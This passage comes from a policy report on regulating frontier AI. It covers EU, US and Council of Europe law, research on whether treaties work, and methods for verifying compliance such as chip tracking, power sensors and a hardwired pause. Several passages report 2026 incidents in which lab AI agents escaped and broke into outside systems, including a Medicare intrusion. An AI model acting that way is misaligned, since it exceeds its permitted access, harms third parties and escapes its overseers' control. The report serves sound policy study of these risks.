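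So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to the 29th. The office required more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data to supply them and describe how they comply with EU copyright rules. It sent separate questions about safety, security and outside evaluation to recipients that the Commission has not named. A company that sends a misleading answer risks a fine, and the AI Office may test the model itself if the answers are insufficient.

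In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament call on the Commission to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

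Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Large maximum fines won't deter companies if the Commission is afraid to impose them, and it has political reasons to be careful. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price".

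The Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market also makes it unclear whether the Act covers the 2026 incidents. The exemption does not cover testing "in real-world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, a definition that hardly fits an agent that escapes. The preamble also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided they are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that an agent that opens strangers' datasets does affect people's rights. The Commission's questions about the incidents suggest that it wants to keep this argument open.

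### American state laws and federal bills

California's SB 53 covers AI developers' internal use of their own models. A large developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover risks from internal use, such as a model getting around oversight. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those risks.

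The lab decides what the framework contains but must then follow it, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This makes some voluntary commitments binding, but only weakly, because a lab can rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A lab could therefore remove a commitment before having to keep it, as Anthropic did with its pause promise. The maximum fine is also small, at about two and a half times the reported $400,000 cost of computing for the outside review of the Hugging Face incident.

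New York's RAISE Act has higher fines for repeat violations, up to $3 million. According to a summary of the American rules by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. The Illinois audits could show whether staff follow a company's procedures, which the published audits of voluntary commitments could not establish.

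These state laws are also vulnerable to federal action. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws, and A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI* described its effect on them as undecided. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but the federal government can challenge them in court and Congress can override them.

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by late November 2026. Tam describes several bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reports, testing before release, or a way to shut down dangerous systems. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced one of the more detailed proposals on 24 September, a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce. Penalties could reach $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A single year-long violation would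 cost up to $91 million, far more than under California's law but, ignoring the exchange rate, only 6% of the €1.5 billion in the European example.

Britain has no general law on frontier AI either. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Tech.eu reports that the government was considering amending the cyber security bill already before Parliament.

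### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the only treaty devoted to AI and open to countries worldwide. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, is separate from the EU. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU have signed the convention. China took no part in the negotiations. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three from Council members. It had not met that requirement in late 2025, more than a year after it opened for signature.

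The parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights. For private companies, each party may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It sets no capability thresholds or fines.

The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. This exception would fit the incidents of 2026 better than the AI Act's wording does. An agent that breaks into a government's medical statistics portal during training could easily interfere with privacy. The exception would matter for OpenAI or Anthropic only if the United States ratified the convention, and even then the United States could choose mild measures.

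| Law or treaty | Position in summer 2026 | Largest penalty | Reach into the labs' internal tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Duties in force, enforcement from 2 August | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Doubtful |
| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | Yes, but under rules the lab writes |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | $3 million for a repeat violation | Too late for these incidents |
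| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | — | Too late for these incidents |
| Council of Europe convention | United States signed but had not ratified | None | Possible in principle, no effect on American labs |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Not yet introduced | $250,000 per violation per day | None unless Congress passes it |

### Research on whether treaties work

The broadest study of treaties is discouraging. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, searched 24,096 records for studies that measured the effects of treaties among three or more countries. They found 224. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and together they covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

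The underlying studies measured very different things, such as trade volumes, child labour and pollution. To compare them, the researchers converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty):

z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

A z above about 2 means chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but z does not measure the size of an effect. An effect of 10 with a standard error of 10 gives a z of 1, while an effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.25 gives a z of 4. A small effect in a large study can therefore have a higher z than a large effect in a small study.

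Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child even had more child labour afterwards. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

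Hoffman and colleagues also compared four ways of holding countries to a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight bodies, transparency requirements, and enforcement. Enforcement meant that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. The team had said in its protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, that it would compare treaties by enforcement mechanism, so it is unlikely to have singled out this result after seeing the data.

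The finding weakens the case for some of the 2026 proposals. The 21 governments that signed September's joint statement suggested a body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene countries, which amounts to oversight and transparency. On this evidence, such a body is unlikely to achieve much unless its members also agree on what happens to a country that breaks the rules.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the review, though. Governments choose which treaties to join, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply. In that case, enforcement would accompany effective treaties without making them effective. A treaty may also have had an effect that researchers could not measure. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties lack sufficiently rigorous studies. Treaties meant to prevent rare disasters are especially hard to assess,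 as are treaties that nearly every country joins, because they leave few non-members for comparison.

*Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, published in 2025, is more hopeful about softer methods than the earlier review, though it doesn't directly answer it. It cites research in which various mechanisms secured compliance even with "soft" international law. But in its own example, the main tool for monitoring global health rules is a report that each country writes about itself, and experts regularly question those reports because they are easy to manipulate.

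Trade treaties may succeed because of their subject more than their drafting. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that trade agreements exchange benefits, so a country that breaks its promise can lose what it got in return. Human rights treaties have no such exchange, since one government loses little when another mistreats its own citizens. In disarmament, by contrast, every country cares whether each of the others complies, so these treaties often rely on inspection.

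A limit on the speed of frontier AI development would resemble a disarmament treaty, because each country would restrain its labs only if it believed the others were doing the same. A promise to notify other countries about escaped AI agents would be more like a trade agreement, because every government would want to receive such warnings.

Two of the review's other findings favour a small agreement. Treaties from smaller forums had larger effects, and Poirier told Nautilus that those with fewer than about five countries seemed to do better than those with hundreds. A handful of countries host nearly all the frontier labs, so a small treaty could cover most of the activity. The effects were also largest around the time of signing. Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies measuring from ratification found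 much smaller effects, and those measuring from entry into force found none. He thinks negotiation changes behaviour more than the legal duty does. Another possible explanation is that governments sign treaties when they are already about to change course.

### Four comparisons

Individual treaties show how this happens better than an average does. Four groups of treaties come up often in arguments about AI or deal with closely related problems.

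**Nuclear weapons.** The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Other countries could detect such tests from far away, and the treaty restricted the three powers relatively little because they could go on testing underground. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for their nuclear material, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The agency can refer violations to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran. North Korea still built a bomb, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s.

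**Biological weapons.** The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of its three founding sponsors and ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the programme until 1992. Compliance is hard to check because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Countries spent years negotiating a verification system, which the United States rejected in 2001.

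**The ozone layer.** The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Goldston, a human rights lawyer, writes that it has phased out 98% of them. A few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and from 1990 rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change. Scientists can also measure the chemicals in the air, which is how they detected illegal production in 2018. They later traced it largely to eastern China.

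**Cybercrime.** The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention and the newer UN Convention against Cybercrime require countries to make hacking a crime and to help each other investigate it. But victims who notice an intrusion often never learn who was responsible, and a government that shelters hackers faces no fixed penalty. Russia and China are not parties to the Budapest Convention. Countries can also fail to act together when they agree that something is wrong. When xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexual images of children, an article in Just Security called this an "easy case" because such images are illegal nearly everywhere, and concluded that the global response had still failed.

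| | Who must hold back | Can others see violations? | Penalty | Substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear tests and safeguards | A few dozen capable states at most | Tests yes, hidden facilities with difficulty | Security Council sanctions | Underground tests, civilian nuclear power |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Any state with good laboratories | Rarely | Complaint to the Security Council | Other weapons, peaceful research |
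| Montreal Protocol | Mainly large chemical companies | Yes | Trade restrictions | New chemicals |
| Cybercrime conventions | Criminals everywhere | Intrusions often, culprits seldom | Prison for individuals, little for states | None |
| Frontier AI | A handful of labs, more as open-weight models improve | Some intrusions, training much less | Not agreed | Less capable models |

Like the industry that made the ozone-depleting chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol, frontier AI is dominated by a few companies, but AI companies have no equally good product to switch to. A hospital can use a slightly older model, but a lab trying to build the world's most capable system won't accept one as a substitute.

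Governments have the most choice over penalties. An article in Lawfare proposes that countries regulate their own labs, share the benefits of safe AI, and deny advanced chips to countries that refuse to comply. It compares controlling chips to controlling highly enriched uranium. Denying chips would be enforcement as Hoffman and colleagues use the term, and it resembles the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol. It would work best against countries that depend on foreign chips, and it becomes weaker as China makes more of its own. It also gives other countries no way to punish the United States.

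The cybercrime conventions cover AI-enabled attacks but probably not unauthorised actions by AI agents. Both require countries to punish *intentional* access to a computer without permission, which leaves the same gap as American hacking law. The Budapest Convention would still be useful because it requires every party to run a contact point that answers requests for help at any hour. The planned hotline between the United States and China could work similarly.

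### How long treaties take

| Treaty | Talks began | Text adopted or signed | Entry into force | Time from talks to force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 5 years 8 months |
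| Early notification of nuclear accidents | July 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 3 months |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | — |
| Budapest Convention | April 1997 | November 2001 | July 2004 | 7 years 3 months |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | February 2022 | December 2024 | After 40 ratifications | — |
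| Council of Europe AI convention | April 2022 | May 2024 | After five ratifications | — |

Starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Diplomats had discussed the ozone layer since 1982, and a framework convention in 1985 prepared the way for the Montreal Protocol. The table uses the first American draft as the starting point for the NPT and the first British draft for the Biological Weapons Convention.

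The signatories of the August letter expected far more attacks within months, and Amodei's forecast covers the period up to September 2027. If treaty talks began in December 2026 and took as long as the Montreal Protocol, the treaty would take effect in early 2029. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, models would by then manage tasks 32 times as long as when talks began. This extrapolates a short trend a long way, but even at half that rate of progress, negotiators would be drafting rules for systems they had never seen. An article in UN Today concludes that a binding global regime "isn't imminent", because UN negotiations need consensus among countries with competing interests.

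The one treaty in the table that took effect quickly is the most useful precedent. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, other countries were furious that the Soviet government had told them so late. Experts drafted a convention that summer, and it was in force by the end of October. It requires countries to promptly tell others about nuclear accidents that may affect them. The process was quick because the treaty required little of countries, needed only three of them to join before it took effect, and followed an accident that nobody could deny. A duty to tell another country when a lab's agent has entered its systems would be about as modest, and the Medicare intrusion gives Australia a reason to propose one.

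Governments can also save time after they have agreed on a text. The members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade applied it "provisionally" from January 1948, less than three months after signing, and continued to do so for over forty years. The agreement was one of the most successful treaties in the review by Hoffman and colleagues. The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten controls on chemicals it already covers without a new round of ratifications. An AI treaty could update its capability thresholds in the same way, which would address much of the complaint that treaties go out of date.

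The quickest way to create a worldwide legal duty is through a UN Security Council resolution. In April 2004, seven months after President George W. Bush asked for such a measure, the Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the resolution and the Biological Weapons Convention could already support a duty to screen orders for synthetic genes, with no new treaty. The paper predicts that even clarifying this would be difficult in today's politics. The United States or China could veto a similar resolution on AI.

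In *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, Lee, a law professor in Seoul, similarly expects a global agreement to take years and thinks emergency measures such as the hotline may be the minimum that countries can agree on now.

### What international law already requires

Countries already have duties to one another that could apply to AI. Koh and Walton call on international lawyers for urgent legal efforts, and those lawyers could work on these duties without waiting for a treaty. Koh belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of lawyers who have published statements on how existing international law applies to cyber operations against health care, elections and infrastructure. More than 100 specialists signed each statement. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that the group also plans to address AI.

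Due diligence is one of the most relevant existing duties. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a country must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of others. A government is not normally responsible for a private company's actions, but it can be responsible for failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm. Applied to AI, this could mean that the United States has to supervise labs once it knows that their agents break into computers abroad, and the disclosures of 2026 would make it hard to deny knowing.

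Two international courts have recently made the duty less vague. According to a commentary from Columbia Law School, they found that the standard is objective and does not depend largely on what a government thinks is enough, and that judges should consider the scientific information, the relevant international standards and the risk of harm, among other factors. If that reading is right, agreed technical standards on isolating agents could acquire some legal weight before anyone made them compulsory. But both decisions were about the environment, and governments disagree about whether the duty applies to computer networks. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish such a rule in cyberspace.

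Enforcement is the larger problem. Australia could protest to Washington over the Medicare intrusion, ask for compensation, or take limited countermeasures if the United States had broken its obligations. It could not easily take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Existing law is a reasonable basis for demanding notice and compensation after an incident, but it is poorly suited to preventing another because it gives no regulator access to a lab and sets no test that a model must pass.

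### Limits of these comparisons

People who want very different policies cite the same treaties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, cites arms control as a precedent for stopping superintelligence development. Chesterman (2021) considers an international AI agency and first discusses the bargain it would rest on. Amodei's essay also refers to nuclear weapons, and the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* finds that comparison the least convincing part of the essay.

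Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a thief can copy a model in minutes and leave the original where it was. A kilogram of enriched uranium is also as dangerous today as in 1970, whereas better training methods can get more ability out of the same number of chips each year. A limit on computing would have to become stricter over time to have the same effect.

Governments made and controlled nuclear weapons, while private companies with shareholders build frontier AI, and many other businesses depend on their products. The chemical industry is a closer match in this respect. But AI differs from ozone-destroying chemicals because its developers hope the next version will help them invent every later product, and some armies think their security depends on it.

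Four cases are also too few to show which feature made the difference. The Montreal Protocol had few producers, visible violations, penalties and good substitutes, so its success doesn't show whether an agreement with only two or three of these would have worked. The Biological Weapons Convention gives a clearer lesson about inspection, because a founding member cheated for nearly two decades and the others could not prove it. Any agreement that limits what labs build in private would be open to the same cheating unless outsiders could detect it.

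## Whether compliance with an international agreement could be verified

No AI treaty has inspectors yet, so nobody has tested whether they could catch a country hiding a training run. The evidence comes from design studies, a few laboratory tests, and estimates of how many chips exist and who owns them. This evidence can show that a method is physically possible, but not how well it would work against a government determined to cheat. Some of the researchers want AI development halted, which is a reason to look closely at their assumptions.

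### What an inspector would have to check

The difficulty of an inspector's job depends on the rule:

- If labs must test their models, the inspector has to know that the tested model is the one the lab actually uses. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that a lab might submit a weaker one. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence.)
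- If training runs must stay within a limit, the inspector has to check how much computing a declared run used, and that the lab did not continue it on other machines.
- If the rules cover internal use, the inspector has to know what a lab's staff and agents do with a model that no outsider can try.
- If some training is forbidden, the inspector has to account for every large group of chips in the country, including any that the government has hidden.

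*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND Corporation working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would confirm that declared computing is what the lab claims and follows the rules. They would also confirm that nobody is doing large-scale undeclared computing, which the paper defines as thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

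A government that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, the government will hide a data centre, and the overall detection rate will be about 30%. A penalty will deter cheating only if that lower rate is high enough.

All these checks focus on chips because software is nearly impossible to count. Unlike a warhead, a model can be copied, so nobody can prove that a lab has kept no other copy. Chips are easier to track because they cannot be copied, come from very few factories, use a great deal of electricity and give off heat.

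Chips used for training are easier to find because training works best when they are close together. According to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*, every chip has to share its results with the others before the next step of training can begin, so a lab links tens of thousands of them into one system. Inference, or running a finished model to answer questions, is easier to spread over many smaller sites.

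### Tracking chips and finding data centres

Inspectors would record each advanced chip at the factory, follow it through packaging and shipping to a registered data centre, and check random samples of the chips until their owners scrapped them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so inspectors would have few factories to watch.

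Chips already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to figures used in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

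Chips can be smuggled when governments control their sale but don't track them afterwards. On 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business. Prosecutors allege that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026) points out that in such cases investigators pieced together the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

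Under an agreement, each government would declare its large data centres and let inspectors in. The inspectors would count the chips, install tamper-evident cameras to show whether anyone moved the chips, and compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms. Nuclear inspectors already use cameras and plans this way.

Governments could use satellites to find undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

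These results apply to sites that nobody tried to hide. A government would find it difficult to hide a site with 100,000 chips, but inspectors could not completely rule one out.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are used for. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do this.

One verification method uses sensors outside the chip, such as power meters. Inspectors use the readings to estimate how much work the chips did, then compare that with the work the lab declared. If the chips used much more power than the declared work needs, the lab may also have done undeclared work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested part of this idea by clamping a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip. They could tell training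 from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. However, they tested only one chip, and a data centre has thousands.

Sensors work best alongside spot checks of the lab's own records. The lab copies its training code, data and intermediate results to a secure computer that both sides trust. Inspectors repeat random segments of the training run and check whether they get roughly the same results. A lab might invent records of a run that never took place, and researchers are still working on tests to detect this.

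Another method is to tap the network. A device between the servers records a random sample of the data passing between them, and a secure computer checks whether the sample is consistent with the declared work. Monitoring all the traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects them.

On-chip verification uses security features built into the chip. Secure boot is meant to let a chip start only with approved system software. That software could log the chip's work and sign the log with a secret key, so nobody could alter it unnoticed. This would give inspectors the clearest view, but existing features are not secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If inspectors could not trust the chips already in use, those chips might have to be replaced, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would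 cost $120 billion.

Labs and governments will also worry that inspectors might steal secrets. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without exposing those secrets. IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme in which monitoring hardware in each data centre takes readings, and a separate data centre that both sides have checked analyses them privately. Only a short answer, such as pass or fail, would need to leave the building. The UK AI Security Institute has already tried confidential testing on a small scale with Anthropic, using security features in existing chips.

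If governments don't trust other ways of verifying compliance, they can turn the AI chips off. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a last resort in which inspectors from a rival country confirm that the chips have no power. This is easy to check, but idle chips generate no revenue, so it would make an agreement much more expensive.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

Baker and colleagues' other three verification layers rely on people. Inspectors could meet lab employees regularly and in private, offer rewards for reporting violations, and compare employees' accounts. Intelligence agencies could look for evidence without the other government's cooperation.

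Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. Methods that rely on such witnesses need no new technology and could begin quickly, but nobody knows how reliable they would be, because a government could give secret work to a small group of loyal staff. That will become easier as AI does more of the research.

| Method | What it could check | Readiness |
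| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images and business records | Large hidden sites | Available now |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Every kind of violation | Available now, reliability unknown |
| On-site inspection and cameras | Declared data centres | Technology available, access not agreed |
| Chip tracking | New chips | Practicable with today's few suppliers, but needs an international register |
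| Power sensors | Undeclared work at known sites | Needs development |
| Repeating parts of a run | Truth of a lab's declaration | Partly developed |
| Network taps | Undeclared work and false declarations | Needs development |
| On-chip records | Almost everything a chip does | Early versions exist, too weak against states |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, and concluded that states could eventually have six largely independent layers of verification. But they expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The layers that are ready now are non-technical, and their reliability is the hardest to estimate.

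### The hardwired pause

Most of these methods monitor chips that could be used to break the rules. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed changing the chips instead. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, explained the plan to Nautilus.

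The change would take several years, and governments would have to do three things:

1. They register existing training-capable chips and monitor them to make sure nobody uses them for forbidden training.
2. Factories switch to inference-only chips, which might run only models that have passed safety tests.
3. As the new chips arrive, owners retire the old ones.

Inference-only chips are realistic because training and inference need different hardware. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, note that an ordinary AI chip uses only a few per cent of its arithmetic capacity while a model generates text, and mainly needs memory. A designer could therefore remove much of the arithmetic hardware and still have a useful product. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) explores a more extreme version, which builds one model's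 weights permanently into the circuits. Such chips sell poorly while new models keep replacing old ones, but a pause would make them more attractive.

The paper mainly considers an evader who secretly trains a model on old chips. Fithian says GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train, and that an evader could not easily disguise this as another use of the chips. In an article for Mint, three of the paper's authors write that a model significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. They accept that inspectors may never detect someone training a small model on one computer.

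They think the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. That rate is the plan's most important assumption, because more efficient methods let anyone evading the agreement do the same work with fewer chips.

Another objection is that the plan depends at first on monitoring tools that Fithian says are still in development, and on a thorough count of existing chips. The companies that own the approved models could also become monopolies, as the paper acknowledges. And if a model is built into a chip, its developer can't retrain it to remove a dangerous flaw.

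The pause might not stop capabilities from improving either. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a model can perform far better if it makes many attempts at a problem, reasons for longer or works with better tools, all of which use inference. An agent that already hacks well could become more dangerous without new training. The pause would also leave Astra-class models in use, so it would do little about attacks that existing models make possible.

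### How many chips a hidden run would need

A rough calculation shows how much depends on training efficiency. Fithian's figures for Astra, taking 100,000 chips and the middle of his range for time, give 100,000 × 5 = 500,000 chip-months. An evader could use fewer chips for longer. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor r each year, a run that starts after t years and lasts m months needs

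chips = 500,000 ÷ (rᵗ × m)

Published estimates of r are very roughly 3. The table also shows a slower case in which r is 2. All the runs last a year. The last two columns are for a model that needs ten times as much computing as Astra, since an evader would probably want a better one than everyone already has.

| Years into the pause | Astra's level, r = 2 | Astra's level, r = 3 | Ten times Astra, r = 2 | Ten times Astra, r = 3 |
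| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 42,000 | 42,000 | 417,000 | 417,000 |
| 2 | 10,400 | 4,600 | 104,000 | 46,000 |
| 4 | 2,600 | 510 | 26,000 | 5,100 |
| 6 | 650 | 57 | 6,500 | 570 |
| 10 | 41 | 1 | 410 | 7 |

At the start, an evader would need a site with several times the 10,000 chips that satellites can usually detect. For the more ambitious model, the number needed falls below 10,000 after about 3.4 years if r is 3, and after 5.4 years if r is 2. Inspectors would then have to rely on their earlier count of the old chips. To rule out a hidden group of 6,500 chips, they could lose track of no more than about 0.03% of today's 20.2 million.

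The true numbers could be higher. Astra's chips are probably more powerful than H100s, so an evader with older chips would need more of them. The calculation also leaves out the experiments labs do before a large run. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers could do fewer experiments, so a single chip is not a serious forecast of what it would take to train a model at Astra's level ten years from now.

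Even so, a ten-year pause seems unlikely to be verifiable unless efficiency gains slow sharply or governments find and retire nearly all the old chips. A two- or three-year pause looks much easier to verify, if the aim is to prevent models much more capable than Astra.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that an agreement is useful only if a country that discovers cheating has time to respond. In the paper's model, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret programme could catch up. A country that would need 12 months to catch the leader at the start of the pause would need only 5.74 months after two years. The shorter this time is, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one side. Halving the cost of monitoring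 delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

Gan's numbers are illustrative, and several come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Plan A, a separate proposal from the same group, includes a five-year pause, which on these numbers would need much cheaper monitoring or other help. The hardwired pause would remove part of the problem because no new training-capable chips would appear, but training methods would still improve.

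### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous AI research. The proposed limits are very low to try to account for efficiency gains.

According to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, the draft would forbid training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It would limit further training of an existing model to 10²³ operations and require monitoring of runs above 10²². The monitoring rules would cover any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s.

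The agreement's threshold of 16 H100 chips is about 600 times smaller than the groups satellites can reliably find, so verification would depend on tracking chips from the factory and gathering existing ones into monitored buildings. The low threshold leaves a large safety margin, because if an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need roughly five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. But many universities and ordinary companies own more than 16 such chips, and far more organisations would therefore have to accept inspection than under a rule for frontier labs.

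Restricting research would slow the efficiency gains that let a hidden training run use fewer chips. It would also be the hardest part of an agreement to verify, since a researcher can have a useful idea without using many chips. The paper accepts that the United States would give up its technological lead and that everyone would miss out on some benefits of better AI.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simpler rule for an American pause, requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. An inspector could check this partly from sales records and would not have to judge which training was dangerous. But the AI Futures Project means the rule as a stopgap until governments have measures in place that allow training to resume.

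### Chip controls as a lever

The concentrated supply of advanced chips makes them easier to track and also gives governments a way to punish violations. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified how they regulate frontier AI. A country that expelled inspectors would keep its old chips but fall behind as they aged.

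Controls can also apply further up the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. *AI breakout time* argues that machines that cost $400 million are much easier to trace than chips that cost $40,000.

Refusing to supply parts would be least effective against the United States, which already has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 15% for China and 5% for the European Union, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*. Fithian thinks such a refusal could slow even a superpower considerably, but that imposing a pause on one would be much harder than getting its agreement.

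A stronger version would build the penalty into the chip, which would work at full speed only if it regularly received a digital permit. Baker and colleagues warn that whoever controlled the permits could abuse them, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Governments would also need to be confident that nobody could disable the mechanism, which they cannot be with today's chips.

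### Which duties could be verified soon

Reporting duties are the easiest place to start. Governments could declare their large data centres and new chips, and others could compare the declarations with satellite images, factory records and visits. The body that 21 governments suggested in September could make these comparisons without seeing any model. If a lab had to report break-ins by its AI agents, victims' records would reveal some unreported break-ins, but many near misses inside the lab would remain hidden.

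Governments could also fairly soon verify compliance with a rule requiring tests before a model's release, because outside testers can run the tests and later check whether the public model behaves like the one they tested. But governments could not yet be sure what a good result means. MIRI notes that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

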